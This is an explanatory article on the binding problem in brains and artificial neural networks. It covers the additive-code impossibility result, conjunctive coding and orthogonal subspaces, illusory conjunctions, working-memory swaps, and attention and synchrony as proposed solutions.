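# The binding problem in distributed neural representations, and whether orthogonal subspaces solve it

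## Why a code can hold every feature and lose the objects

The binding problem is how a system that registers the features of several things at once keeps track of which features go together. Someone who looks at a red square and a blue circle registers red, blue, square and circle, and also knows that the square is the red one. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Kording, 2026) distinguishes feature information (something is blue, something is a circle) from binding information (the circle is blue). A system can have complete feature information and no binding information. Researchers study the problem in both brains and artificial neural networks, and the same arithmetic applies to both because they represent things in the same general way.

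A brain or an artificial network consists of many units, which are real or artificial neurons, and a single number can describe how active each unit is at any moment. Listing these numbers in a fixed order gives a vector, or equivalently a point in a space with one axis per unit. In a *distributed code*, each item corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Such codes can represent many items with relatively few units. They also give similar items similar patterns, so what a network learns about one item partly carries over to similar ones. A *decoder* is anything that takes the vector as input and returns an answer about the world, such as a later group of neurons or a statistical classifier in a laboratory. The binding problem concerns what any decoder could recover from the vector.

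### Four units and two offers

Suppose an animal sees two offers of juice on a screen, one on the left and one on the right, and one is worth more. Four units represent the scene, each either on (1) or off (0). One responds to anything on the left, one to anything on the right, one to a high-value offer and one to a low-value offer. When two offers are present, the patterns of activity they produce add together.

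| | left | right | high | low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high offer on the left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| low offer on the right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **both together** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** |
| low offer on the left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| high offer on the right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **both together** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

The two scenes require opposite choices but produce the same four numbers. A decoder can correctly determine that each side has an offer and that one offer is high and the other low, but it can only guess at random which side to pick.

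Frank Rosenblatt, who designed an early neural network called the perceptron, published a version of this problem in 1961. Von der Malsburg, in *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, retells it with four neurons that respond to a triangle, a square, anything in the upper half of the visual field and anything in the lower half. An output neuron is meant to detect a square in the upper half, and it fires whenever the "square" and "upper" neurons are active together. It therefore fires wrongly when a triangle is above a square, because the square activates one of those neurons and the triangle activates the other. People make errors of the same type, called illusory conjunctions, when they see a display too briefly. Von der Malsburg calls the merging of several objects' features into one indistinct whole the "superposition catastrophe".

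### The general result

On–off units are crude, and one might hope that a richer code would escape. Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, show that richness makes no difference as long as the code is additive. Let f(p, v) be the pattern, over all the units, that a single offer at position p with value v produces. The code is additive if this pattern splits into a part that depends on position alone and a part that depends on value alone:

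> f(p, v) = f_pos(p) + f_val(v)

Suppose also that two offers together produce the sum of their separate patterns. Then the totals are:

> true pair: f_pos(p1) + f_val(v1) + f_pos(p2) + f_val(v2)
>
> swapped pair: f_pos(p1) + f_val(v2) + f_pos(p2) + f_val(v1)

The two totals contain the same four terms in a different order, so they are equal. No decoder can tell the two scenes apart, because any later computation receives the same input for both and must give the same output. If the units are noisy, both scenes produce the same distribution of inputs, so the best achievable score is 50%.

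The argument holds for any shape of f_val, including one where a unit fires most for middling values and falls silent at the extremes. It also holds when individual units respond to both features. A unit whose activity rises by 1 for left and by 1 for high is sensitive to both position and value, but it is still additive.

The impossibility result applies only to codes in which the two offers' patterns add up, and real neurons do not add so neatly. Suppose the unit just described responds to whichever offer drives it more strongly instead of to their sum. It then gives 2 for a high offer on the left with a low one on the right, and 1 for the swapped scene. An interaction between objects can therefore also distinguish the two scenes.

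The ambiguity grows with the number of objects. If n objects all differ from one another in both features, n! pairings give the same total. That is 6 pairings for three objects and 120 for five.

An additive code still has advantages. It can represent ten positions and ten values with 20 feature units, whereas a code with a separate unit for each combination needs 100. Because f_val is the same at every position, a decoder trained to detect high offers on the left will also work on the right without further training. Any solution to the binding problem could lose some of these advantages.

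### Breaking the tie

Now add a third part to the response, which depends on the combination of position and value:

> f(p, v) = f_pos(p) + f_val(v) + f_conj(p, v)

Johnston and colleagues call this the conjunctive part. Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space*, an earlier version of the study, define a conjunctive response by exclusion: no weighted sum of a neuron's responses to value and to position reproduces it. Subtract the swapped total from the true one and the additive parts cancel as before, which leaves

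> Δ = f_conj(p1, v1) + f_conj(p2, v2) − f_conj(p1, v2) − f_conj(p2, v1)

If Δ is large compared with the noise, a decoder can separate the scenes.

Adding four units to the four-unit code, one each for high-left, low-left, high-right and low-right, separates the two scenes. The original units still give (1, 1, 1, 1) for both, but the extra ones give (1, 0, 0, 1) when the high offer is on the left and (0, 1, 1, 0) when it is on the right. The distance between those patterns is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. For the general case, Johnston and colleagues assume that each combination shifts the pattern by the same amount in its own direction, perpendicular to the others. They write d_N for the distance between the shifts of any two single offers (√2 in the example) and find that the two confusable scenes are √2·d_N apart. This distance doesn't depend on the additive part of the code, so making high and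 low offers more different from each other doesn't help binding if the extra difference is the same on both sides of the screen.

A decoder's error rate depends on the size of the gap between the two patterns relative to the noise. In the eight-unit example, suppose the noise along the line joining the two patterns has a standard deviation of 1. A decoder that chooses the nearer pattern errs when noise moves the activity past the halfway point, a distance of 1, which happens about 16% of the time. Halving the standard deviation lowers the error rate to about 2%.

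The example uses a specialist unit for each combination. Von der Malsburg explains that this cannot be the general solution because the number of combinations grows faster than the number of neurons. Ten features with ten possible values each already make ten billion combinations. But a conjunctive term does not require specialists. Johnston and colleagues derive it from *nonlinear mixed selectivity*, in which a neuron responds to several features and its response to one depends on another. A neuron might fire more for high offers than for low ones on the left, and do the reverse on the right. A population of such neurons carries a conjunctive term even if none of them represents a single pairing.

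### When the problem does not arise

A single object is unambiguous even in the additive code, because (1, 0, 1, 0) is the pattern for a high offer on the left and for no other offer. Two objects that share one of their two features are also unambiguous, because swapping the shared feature changes nothing. If both offers are high, for example, swapping their values leaves the same two offers. The four-unit code would therefore pass any test of whether a decoder can find the features, and every test that used one object at a time. Huang, Li and colleagues argue in *The Binding Problem in Vision Models* that studies of neural networks have largely asked whether individual features can be decoded and have overlooked how features are linked into objects.

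The problem also disappears if the system never adds the patterns together. If it stores the two offers in separate vectors, each vector represents a single object, which is the easy case. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, call such a container a slot, and describe one slot per object as the simplest way to keep objects separate. If the system fills every slot using the same learned weights, the features have the same format in each, and objects stay easy to compare. However, the number of slots is typically fixed in advance, and a further process has to assign objects to slots without putting the same object in all of them.

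### Angles between subspaces

Slots built from separate units are one case of a more general arrangement, which can be described geometrically. The activity of two units can be plotted as a point on a plane, with the first unit on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. If the offers have graded values, raising the value of the left offer moves the point in a direction v_L, and raising the value of the right offer moves it in a direction v_R. Both v_L and v_R are drawn as arrows of length 1.

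If both arrows point the same way, the point's position gives only the total. A left offer of 3 with a right offer of 1 lands four steps out, and so does a left offer of 1 with a right offer of 3. If the arrows are at right angles, one horizontal and one vertical, the two scenes land at (3, 1) and (1, 3), and a decoder can read each value off its own axis. If the arrows are 60° apart, the scenes land at roughly (3.5, 0.9) and (2.5, 2.6). These are still different points, but in the first scene a decoder that measures how far the point lies along v_L gets 3.5, which is the left offer's 3 plus 0.5 from the right offer. This interference is called *crosstalk*. A decoder fitted to both arrows can correct for it. Johnston and colleagues show that without noise the correction is exact at every angle, unless the arrows are parallel or point in exactly opposite directions. With noise, the estimates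 get less reliable as the angle between the arrows narrows.

A *subspace* is the set of all patterns that can be made by combining a few chosen directions. One direction gives a line, and two give a plane. Two subspaces are *orthogonal* when every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other, so activity in one has no component in the other. They are *semi-orthogonal* when they are partly aligned. When each subspace is a single direction, the cosine of the angle between them measures their alignment. Johnston and colleagues call this the subspace correlation. It is 1 for parallel directions, 0.5 at 60° and 0 for perpendicular ones. Orthogonal subspaces can share units. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, and each involves both units.

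The geometry and the conjunctive term turn out to describe the same thing. Go back to offers that are simply high or low, and let v_L be the full change in the pattern when a left offer goes from low to high, with v_R the same for a right offer. In an additive code the position part cancels, both arrows equal f_val(high) − f_val(low), and the four possible offers sit at the corners of a rectangle. A conjunctive term can bend the figure so that the two arrows differ, and the gap Δ between the true and the swapped scene is exactly v_L − v_R. In the eight-unit code the arrows stand 60° apart. (Strictly, a difference in length would also do when there are only two values. If a high offer adds 2 on the left and 1 on the right along the same line, all four combinations give different totals. With graded values many combinations give the same total, and the trick fails.)

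Johnston and colleagues propose that the brain uses this geometry, a hypothesis they call *binding-by-subspace*. One population of neurons would encode the values of different offers along different directions, so the direction would indicate which position a value belongs to. Full orthogonality would separate the offers most reliably, but the population would need a new subspace for every distinguishable position, and a decoder trained on left offers would not generalize to right ones. They therefore expected semi-orthogonal subspaces, and looked for them in recordings from monkeys choosing between two gambles. More generally, the hypothesis is that a distributed system can hold several objects in one vector if each object's features have their own set of directions, roughly perpendicular to those of the other objects. An older scheme, the tensor product, builds such directions explicitly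 by multiplying a vector for the position by a vector for the value.

Evidence about angles can establish only that a decoder could recover the pairing from the activity. Evidence from errors or interventions is needed to tell whether the brain or the network itself recovers the pairing and acts on it.

### Which binding problem

The word "binding" covers several problems. *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding* recounts how Feldman divided them into coordination, the subjective unity of perception, the binding of visual features, and the binding of variables, such as words to their places in a sentence. The arithmetic above applies to features and variables but not to subjective unity, which Percy and Gómez-Emilsson (2025) call phenomenal binding in *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*. They ask why a person has one experience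 with many contents instead of many small experiences side by side.

Functional binding, by contrast, succeeds if the system acts appropriately because it has connected the right pieces of information. A system could do that by processing the objects one at a time, whereas a unified experience requires the contents to be present together. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson allow that phenomenal binding may be a special type of functional binding, but they deny that anyone can assume so. They also reject the proposal that explaining how the brain combines information across the senses would resolve the puzzle of unity, because such an explanation concerns information processing and does not explain experience. The four-unit code can be studied without settling these questions, because its failure is functional and can be observed when an animal chooses the wrong side.

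Within functional binding, Greff and colleagues separate three tasks. *Segregation* means forming objects out of raw input, such as working out which patches of an image make up a pear. *Representation* means holding several objects at once without mixing up their features. *Composition* means using the objects in comparisons, inferences and plans. The derivation above applies f to one offer at a time, so it assumes segregation and is a result about representation. Greff and colleagues observe that a network can avoid the superposition catastrophe by learning separate features for each object, but it then lacks the common format that composition needs to compare them. Johnston and colleagues identify the same drawback in full orthogonality, from a different starting point.

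### Whether brains face the problem at all

In *Beyond binding*, Scholte and de Haan (2025) suspect that vision scientists created the binding problem by assuming that the brain processes colour, form and motion in separate areas and must then reunite them. They cite evidence that visual neurons and regions respond to several features at once, and add that deep neural networks process images well without separating features and rejoining them. They think the visual cortex represents patterns of features that naturally occur together.

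The additive result shows why finding neurons that respond to several features is not enough to establish binding. Such neurons may respond additively, and an entire brain area of them would still confuse the swapped scenes. Brain imaging suggests that this could be happening. *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century* (Taylor and Karakose-Akbiyik, 2026), a set of symposium abstracts, includes a study in which Taylor and Yaoda Xu decoded both colour and form from all but one region of the human ventral visual pathway, which serves object recognition. The regions generally carried the two features independently, however, and held little information about particular conjunctions. Imaging averages over very many neurons, so it could have missed a fine-grained conjunctive code, but the result shows that features can share a region without any sign of being bound there. In artificial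 networks trained to recognise objects, Taylor and Xu found that the coding of colour and form became more conjunctive at later stages of processing.

Natural co-occurrence does not remove the difficulty either. It may help bind yellow to a banana, because bananas are usually yellow. But it does not help with the example Scholte and de Haan use to introduce the problem, a red car and a blue bicycle, because a blue car and a red bicycle would be just as natural.

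Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, replies with cases in which people systematically bind the wrong features. In one display, the dots at the edges have the opposite pairing of colour and direction of motion from the dots in the centre. People who look near the centre can see the edge dots with the centre's pairing. Arnold concedes that neurons tuned to several features may make the problem different from the one earlier researchers had in mind. But these errors are hard to explain if the visual system never has to pair colours with motions.

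## Errors people make when features come apart

If the visual system detects features in one step and pairs them in another, it should sometimes detect features correctly but pair them wrongly. Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt tried to produce these errors, called illusory conjunctions, in experiments they published in 1982 as *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (reprinted in 2012). They thought people need focused attention to join features correctly, so they showed participants several objects very briefly and gave them something else to attend to.

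### Seeing a red N that was not there

*Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) describes an experiment in which participants looked for a target such as a red N. Three coloured letters flashed up in a row between two black digits. Participants had to report the digits first, then say whether the target had been present.

Someone who wrongly reports seeing a red N may have paired the N with another letter's red, or may simply have mistaken green for red. To separate these errors, Treisman and Schmidt compared two kinds of display without the target. The first kind contained both of the target's features on different letters, such as a green N, a red X and a blue S, while the second lacked one of them, such as a green N, a brown X and a blue S. Participants could mistake the N's colour in either display, but only the first contained a red that they could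 wrongly pair with the N. They said "yes" to 68% of displays that contained the target, 35% of the first kind without it and 22% of the second. The gap of 13 percentage points between the last two is the evidence for illusory conjunctions, and 22% is the rate of false reports without them.

Participants could also produce such a gap without seeing any false combination, by counting how many of the target's features they had noticed. Prinzmetal tested this with displays of small circles arranged in two strings. Two circles each contained a short line, and twelve participants said whether any circle contained a plus sign. When one line was vertical and the other horizontal, they falsely reported a plus on 22% of trials if both lines were in the same string and on 15% if they were in different strings. When the lines were parallel, the rates were 7% and 5%. The lines were equally far apart in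 both arrangements and equally far from the centre of gaze, so counting features cannot explain why participants reported more pluses when the same two lines belonged to one visual group. Five participants also remarked, unprompted, that they sometimes saw more pluses or lines than they had been told to expect.

Treisman and Schmidt also asked people to describe what they had seen. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, summarise an experiment with four coloured shapes between two digits. After the display, a marker showed which shape to describe. Participants mistakenly gave that shape a feature of another shape more often than a feature that was not on the screen. The difference disappeared in a version without the digit task.

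### Damage to the parietal lobe

The parietal lobe helps people locate things and direct attention to them. In *Attention and Feature Integration*, Cohen and Rafal (1991) tested a woman with damage to one parietal lobe. While she was reporting digits in the middle of the display, she made many more illusory conjunctions on the side opposite the damage than on the same side as the damage. Without the digit task, she made far fewer on the affected side.

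A patient known as R.M. had strokes that damaged the parietal cortex on both sides of his brain. UC Davis' *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together* reports that he saw a yellow X when Friedman-Hill, Robertson and Treisman showed him a red X and a yellow O. He told them that a colour was "floating off to one side". He made such errors on 23% of trials even when he could look for up to ten seconds, so brief viewing cannot be the cause.

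R.M. was also greatly impaired at reporting an item's position, whether on the screen or relative to another item, according to *A world unglued*, a review of patients who can see only one object at a time. His errors may therefore have started with the loss of location information. In *A Formal Theory of Feature Binding in Object Perception*, Ashby and colleagues (1996) propose that illusory conjunctions in healthy people have the same cause, because people identify the features correctly but are unsure where each one was. Their model fitted two new experiments better than a model derived from Treisman and Schmidt's theory. On this account, illusory conjunctions are still real binding errors, since someone who registers red but not its place lacks the information needed to assign it to the right letter.

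### Guessing, crowding and mistaken letters

Other explanations do not involve a binding error. Donk (1999), in *Illusory conjunctions are an illusion*, considers a person who sees a red T and a green O and reports a green T. The person may have mistaken the O for a T and then reported its colour correctly. Donk changed the task to separate this mistake from faulty binding, and concluded that faulty binding did not cause the errors with colours and letters. Prinzmetal and colleagues (2001) replied in *Illusory conjunctions are alive and well* that such confusions do occur but leave many published findings unexplained. The illusory pluses seem to be one of these findings, because if people were mistaking a single line for a plus, it should not matter much whether the other line was parallel to it.

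Henderson and McClelland attribute many illusory conjunctions to crowding, the difficulty of identifying an object in peripheral vision when others are close to it. Crowding typically occurs when the gap between objects is less than about 40–70% of the target's distance from the centre of gaze. At these distances, illusory conjunctions occur with or without a second task, and in displays lasting 15 seconds as well as 150 milliseconds, so they do not require overloaded attention. But some experiments have found illusory conjunctions between objects much further apart, including objects on opposite sides of the display, which crowding cannot explain.

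Forgetting could still explain errors between objects that far apart, because participants usually reported the digits first and might have forgotten which features went together in the meantime. Henderson and McClelland tested this with a target letter on one side of the centre and a distracting O on the other, each in a different one of four possible colours. Someone guessing the target's colour would wrongly name the O's colour half as often as the two absent colours combined, so only errors above that rate counted as illusory conjunctions. The excess vanished when participants reported the letter before the digits, but they may also have paid less attention to the digits once they knew that the letter came first. In a later experiment, participants learned the order of report only after the display had gone. The excess then shrank for letters reported first but did not disappear, so forgetting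 can explain only part of the effect.

Participants' confidence also suggests that they weren't just guessing when they mixed up features. In *The eye that binds*, people reported the identity and colour of two letters, usually starting with the one on the left. They were more accurate and more confident about the left letter, but they also gave it the other letter's colour more often.

Ro, Pierce and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Visual Feature Binding*, used a statistical model to separate guesses from binding errors. They flashed a triangle and a diamond of different colours for 150 milliseconds. Eighteen participants judged two letters on either side of the shapes, and then chose the triangle's colour and orientation from six options. Participants were right 35% of the time. On 23% of trials they chose the right orientation with the diamond's colour, and they chose each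 of the other four options about 10% of the time. The model estimates how often people identify each feature and, separately, how often they pair the features correctly. The average pairing score was 0.58, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, so participants who had identified the features paired them only slightly better than chance.

Some of these errors may have other causes. The shapes were only 1° apart, at 3° and 4° from the centre of gaze, which is close enough for crowding. Ro and colleagues had also chosen similar shapes to produce more errors, which makes it easier to mistake the diamond for the triangle. Error rates from such experiments also don't indicate how often people misbind features in daily life. *Demystifying visual awareness* points out that Treisman and Schmidt adjusted the display time until the task was neither too easy nor impossible.

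### Swaps in working memory

People make similar errors with objects they saw clearly but have to remember for a few seconds. In a typical experiment, several coloured bars appear for one second, each at a different angle. After a blank second, a bar in one of those colours appears at a random angle, and the participant turns it to the angle they remember for that colour. Because the answer can be any angle, researchers can measure both how large the error is and whether the answer matches another bar. Reporting the angle of the wrong bar is called a swap.

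A single answer near another bar's angle could be a lucky guess, so researchers estimate the rate of swaps from many trials. Bays, Catalao and Husain introduced the standard method in 2009. They assumed that each answer comes from one of three sources: a somewhat imprecise memory of the right item (the target), an equally imprecise memory of another item, or a random guess. As *mixtur*, a software package for analysing these experiments, sets it out, the probability of an answer is

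> p(answer) = p_t · φ(answer − target) + p_n · [average over the other items of φ(answer − item)] + p_u · 1/(2π)

Here φ is a bell-shaped curve wrapped around a circle, and its width measures imprecision. The weights p_t, p_n and p_u are the proportions of target answers, swaps and guesses, and they add to 1. Suppose someone remembers three items and the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Then 70% of the answers cluster around the target, 10% around each of the other two items, and 10% are spread evenly over all angles. Fitting the model means finding the weights and width that make a participant's answers most probable.

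Matthey, Bays and Dayan (2015), in *A Probabilistic Palimpsest Model of Visual Short-term Memory*, checked that the swaps in one such data set were more than chance matches. They replaced the other items' values with random ones and refitted the model. Answers matched the real values more often than the random ones, whether there were two, four or six items. Swapping was significant in 8 of 12 participants with two items, 7 with four and 10 with six. Swaps became more common as the number of items grew. Matthey and colleagues report that the rate varies widely between studies, from no swaps at all to as many as 30% of all errors when there was a lot to remember.

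Design explains some of this variation. Pagnotta, Santo-Angles and colleagues (2026), in *Alpha phase coding supports feature binding during working memory maintenance*, analysed a task meant to provoke swaps. It showed 26 people three coloured circles for a fifth of a second, and two seconds later asked for the location of each colour in turn. On average, participants made at least one swap on 116 of 500 trials and placed all three circles accurately on only 93. (Brain recordings also differed between these two kinds of trial.)

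Some apparent swaps are probably guesses. A person who has forgotten which colour was at the marked place may name any colour they remember, and the mixture model will count the answer as a swap. *Evidence from multifeature whole-report in visual short-term memory* (Tabi, Husain and Manohar, 2026) cites work by Pratte that used participants' confidence to distinguish swaps from guesses. When participants were unsure, their wrong answers came equally often from near and distant items, as guesses would. When they were confident, their wrong answers tended to come from the item most similar to the target on the cued feature, which is the closest item if the cue is a location.

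### The palimpsest model

The mixture model measures swaps but does not explain them. Models that store each item in a separate group of neurons do not explain them either, because the items never mix. Matthey and colleagues instead suppose that one group of neurons stores every item, with the patterns laid over one another. They named their model after the palimpsest, a manuscript with new writing on top of old.

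The model has three stages. First, each item produces a pattern of activity. Every unit has a preferred angle θ and a preferred colour γ, and its average response to an item with angle a and colour c is proportional to

> exp[τ₁ cos(a − θ) + τ₂ cos(c − γ)]

τ₁ sets how sharply the unit is tuned to angle, and τ₂ sets how sharply it is tuned to colour. If τ₂ is zero, the unit ignores colour and is a pure feature unit. If both are above zero, the unit responds strongly only to its preferred combination. The exponential turns the sum into a product, so the effect of the angle depends on the colour. Units tuned to both features therefore supply the conjunctive term that an additive code lacks.

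Second, the model adds the patterns of all the items. Each pattern has its own random noise, so with N items the noise variance is N times as large as with one.

Third, the model receives a colour as a cue and calculates the posterior, which is the probability of each angle given that colour and the stored total. To keep the calculation simple, it handles one item at a time and treats the others as background noise. It then draws its answer at random from the posterior, so an angle that is twice as probable comes up twice as often.

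If the memory holds a red bar and a blue bar, and every unit is a pure feature unit, the total does not show which angle belonged to the red bar, just as in the four-unit code. The posterior for "red" therefore has two equally high peaks, one at each bar's angle, and the model gives the wrong bar's angle about half the time.

Replacing some feature units with conjunctive ones lowers the wrong peak. Matthey and colleagues simulated 200 units representing two bars at very different angles. Swaps fell dramatically once about 40% of the units were conjunctive, and with 50% or more, over three quarters of the answers belonged to the correct bar. However, conjunctive units record a single feature less efficiently than feature units do, so as their share rises, the correct peak gets wider and the answers become less precise.

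A mixture of the two types of unit fits human errors best, because feature units alone produce too many swaps and conjunctive units alone produce almost none. For one set of human data, the best mixture was 85% conjunctive. The conjunctive units do not have to be neatly arranged. Matthey and colleagues also tried a second layer of units, each of which added up the responses of a random selection of feature units and responded only above a threshold. This version fitted the decline in precision about as well.

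The model explains why swaps increase with the number of items. More items bring more noise and overlap, so the same conjunctive units suppress the wrong peaks less effectively. The model can also account for the studies that found no swaps, if their participants had enough conjunctive information. But the share of conjunctive units is adjusted to fit the data, which makes the model harder to test. Matthey and colleagues aimed to reproduce the general pattern of human errors, not their exact size, and their simulated answers clustered around the wrong items less strongly than people's did.

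More specifically, the model predicts that conjunctive units can't prevent swaps between items that are too similar. In one simulation, three items differed from their neighbours by about 13° in both angle and colour, while the tuning curves of the conjunctive units were about 25° wide. All three items activated the same units, and swaps occurred whatever the proportion of conjunctive units. When the items were about 57° apart, a code with mostly conjunctive units recalled the right one. The confident errors Pratte reported, which favoured the item most similar to the cue, fit this prediction.

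The simulations also show that the mixture model's estimate of guessing can include answers given when no item was missing from memory. The palimpsest model stores every item and never guesses, but noise sometimes produces an answer far from every item's angle, which the mixture model classifies as a guess.

### Does the other item change too?

The word "swap" suggests that two items exchange features. Suppose someone sees a red dot on the left and a blue dot on the right, and later reports that the left dot was blue. If they would also call the right dot red, they have exchanged the colours. If they would call it blue, or guess at random, the error affects only one side. Most experiments have participants report only one item, so the results cannot distinguish these cases.

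Tabi and colleagues showed participants three coloured dots, either together or one after another, and four seconds later asked them to reproduce the colour and location of all three. On some trials participants had no cue and could choose which dot to report first. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how many errors were true swaps and how many were one-sided, and concluded that not all misbinding errors are swaps.

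One-sided errors, such as reporting two blue dots when one was red, limit what the additive code can explain. The code gives the same total only for scenes with exactly the same features, so two blue dots would produce a different total from a red dot and a blue one. A decoder that processes the whole scene at once would either swap the colours or get them right, and would report two blue dots only if noise or forgetting had also damaged the record of the features. A decoder that looks up one item at a time, as the palimpsest model does, could return "blue" for both places even with a complete record, because its two answers need not be consistent.

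## Keeping objects apart by attention, dedicated neurons or timing

People usually pair features correctly, so the brain must somehow distinguish a scene from one with the same features paired differently. Long before anyone proposed separate subspaces, researchers suggested that the brain processes one object at a time, that it has neurons for combinations of features, or that the neurons for different objects fire at different times. Engineers have since built versions of these mechanisms into artificial networks, including one that puts objects on orthogonal axes.

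### One object at a time

The four-unit code is ambiguous only when two offers are active together, so a brain could avoid the problem by suppressing all but one. Feature integration theory, which Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade published in 1980, uses this approach. *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* summarises the theory as follows. The visual system first codes colour, brightness, orientation and direction of motion separately, and attention then joins the features of one object before moving on to the next.

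The theory explains why some searches are slow. Roelfsema (2023), in *Solving the binding problem*, gives the example of looking for a red vertical line among green vertical and red horizontal ones. Neither feature alone identifies the target, so the viewer has to attend to the lines one after another. Recordings from V4, a mid-level visual area, suggest that attention reduces the influence of unattended objects on a neuron's response. *Visual attention* describes a monkey searching for a red vertical bar while another bar lies in the same neuron's receptive field, the part of the scene to which the neuron responds. When the monkey attends to the red bar, the neuron fires as if that bar were alone.

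Binding features may not always require attention. In Taylor and Karakose-Akbiyik's symposium, Peter Tse and colleagues report that as people practise searching for a combination of features, extra distractors slow them down less and less. The improvement carries over to combinations they did not practise.

Once attention moves on from an object, memory must keep the object's features bound together. An animal comparing two juices, for example, must remember the value of the left offer while it looks at the right one. If its memory adds the two offers together in the same additive code, different pairings of value and side again produce the same activity. Cer and O'Reilly, in *Neural Mechanisms of Binding in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, assign this binding to the hippocampus, which quickly stores whole combinations as patterns with little overlap, and the prefrontal cortex, which keeps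 a few items active. Swaps of features between items in working memory suggest that such storage is fallible.

### Neurons for combinations

A brain with a neuron for every possible object would not need to represent objects one at a time, but it would need far too many neurons. D features with F possible values each have F^D combinations. Cer and O'Reilly consider 32 features with 16 values each, which would require 16³², or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, neurons.

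Neurons that respond to pairs of values are much cheaper. There are 496 ways to choose two of the 32 features and 256 combinations of values for each choice, so about 127,000 neurons would cover every pair. But pairs do not always settle which objects are present. Compare these two scenes:

| Scene A | Scene B |
|---|---|
| big red square | big red circle |
| big blue circle | big blue square |
| small red circle | small red square |
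| small blue square | small blue circle |

Each scene contains one big red thing, one red square, one big square, and one of each of the other nine pairs. If the neurons for pairs simply add up their responses, their totals are the same for both scenes.

In coarse conjunctive coding, a neuron responds to several unrelated combinations of features. O'Reilly and Busby (2001), in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, give an example with three colours and three shapes. Six units each detect one colour or shape, and a seventh responds to a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle. A red circle with a green square activates the seventh unit, but a red square with a green circle does not. The same unit separates all nine pairs of scenes that the first six confuse. With four colours and four shapes, one unit of this kind would not be enough, because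 some pairs of scenes would contain none of its preferred combinations.

To estimate how few units a coarse code could use, Cer and O'Reilly count the possible scenes. With N objects there are (F^D)^N of them, and a set of on–off units can give each scene its own pattern only if it has at least

> log₂ (F^D)^N = N · D · log₂ F

units. For four objects with 32 features of 16 values, that is 4 × 32 × 4 = 512. This is a lower limit, and Cer and O'Reilly note that a real network might be unable to learn such a compact code. *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* cites a separate calculation by Ghose and Maunsell, who concluded that the visual cortex has enough neurons to represent every visual scene a person can distinguish.

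O'Reilly and Busby tested whether a network would learn a coarse code by itself. They showed it two objects on a four-by-four grid and asked what was at a given place, where a given object was, or how the two objects were arranged. The network had 200 hidden units for 62,400 possible displays. After training on about a quarter of the displays, it answered about 95% of questions correctly when familiar objects appeared in new places. After training on about a tenth, it reached 80%. For objects it had never seen, its error rate levelled off at about 15%. Some hidden units responded to combinations of object, place and relation, while others responded to a place whatever was in it or to an object's features wherever it was.

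Results like these weaken the objection that conjunctive codes cannot generalise. Coarse coding and subspaces are also partly complementary, because coarse-coded units supply the conjunctive term that sets the subspaces at an angle. The main weakness of such codes is speed. Cer and O'Reilly acknowledge that they take a lot of training to form and cannot quickly store something new. O'Reilly and Busby think the brain still needs attention to select one object or conversation at a time.

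### Firing in step

Christoph von der Malsburg proposed that the timing of neurons' firing could show which features belong together. Peter Milner had suggested something similar, and Wolf Singer, Charles Gray and others developed the idea into the hypothesis of *binding by synchrony*, according to *Neural synchrony in cortical networks*. Under this hypothesis, neurons that represent the features of one object fire together, at a different moment from those that represent another object's features.

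In the four-unit code, a high offer on the left and a low one on the right would make activity alternate between (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). The swapped scene would alternate between (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). A burst's position within the cycle, called its phase, indicates which object it belongs to. No unit needs to specialise in a combination of features, so the code works for unfamiliar objects. But any decoder that adds up activity over a whole cycle gets (1, 1, 1, 1) for both scenes.

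In 1989 Gray and colleagues found supporting evidence in cats. Neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first reach the cortex, fired in closer synchrony when they responded to one long bar of light than when they responded to two shorter bars. They fired rhythmically in the gamma range, about 30–80 cycles per second, so each cycle lasted roughly 12–33 milliseconds.

Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon criticised the synchrony hypothesis in 1999, and Roelfsema has since gathered evidence against it. One problem is that gamma synchrony disappears between neurons more than a few millimetres apart, but the neurons that respond to a giraffe's head and legs can be centimetres apart in human V1.

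Roelfsema and colleagues also tested the hypothesis directly. Monkeys had to follow a curve from a central point to a circle at its far end and ignore a second curve. If synchrony binds, V1 neurons that respond to two parts of the same curve should fire together more than neurons that respond to different curves. But the correlations were about 0.01 in both cases, and one monkey could do the task even though its neurons showed no synchrony.

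Other experiments suggest that the brain doesn't depend on such precise timing. Histed and Maunsell used light to add the same number of spikes to neurons in mouse V1, either in a burst lasting a few milliseconds or spread over 100 milliseconds. The mice detected both equally well. This evidence is indirect, because detecting spikes is not the same as pairing features. In a study of monkeys remembering two items, Siegel and colleagues could decode the items about 7% more accurately at the best phase of the gamma cycle than at the worst. But Roelfsema points out that decoding accuracy for both items stayed above 90% of its maximum throughout the cycle, so phase did not keep them apart.

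Slower rhythms can connect more distant neurons, and some recent work links them to binding. At the same symposium, Ana Chica and colleagues reported stronger alpha and beta rhythms when people joined colour and shape correctly than when they made mistakes. But they associated the stronger rhythms with preparation and with ignoring distractors. A stronger rhythm also does not show that each object has its own phase. Roelfsema doubts that alpha is essential, because some people have no clear alpha rhythm and it weakens when something appears in view.

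Even with perfect synchrony, the brain would still have to work out which neurons should fire together, and other neurons would have to detect which ones did. Cer and O'Reilly imagine a task in which a person presses a left button for a red triangle with a blue square and a right button for a blue triangle with a red square. A neuron with equally strong connections from the units for red, blue, triangle and square receives the same total input in both cases. It could detect red and triangle firing together if its connections from those two units were stronger, but it would then be a conjunction neuron, which synchrony was supposed to make unnecessary.

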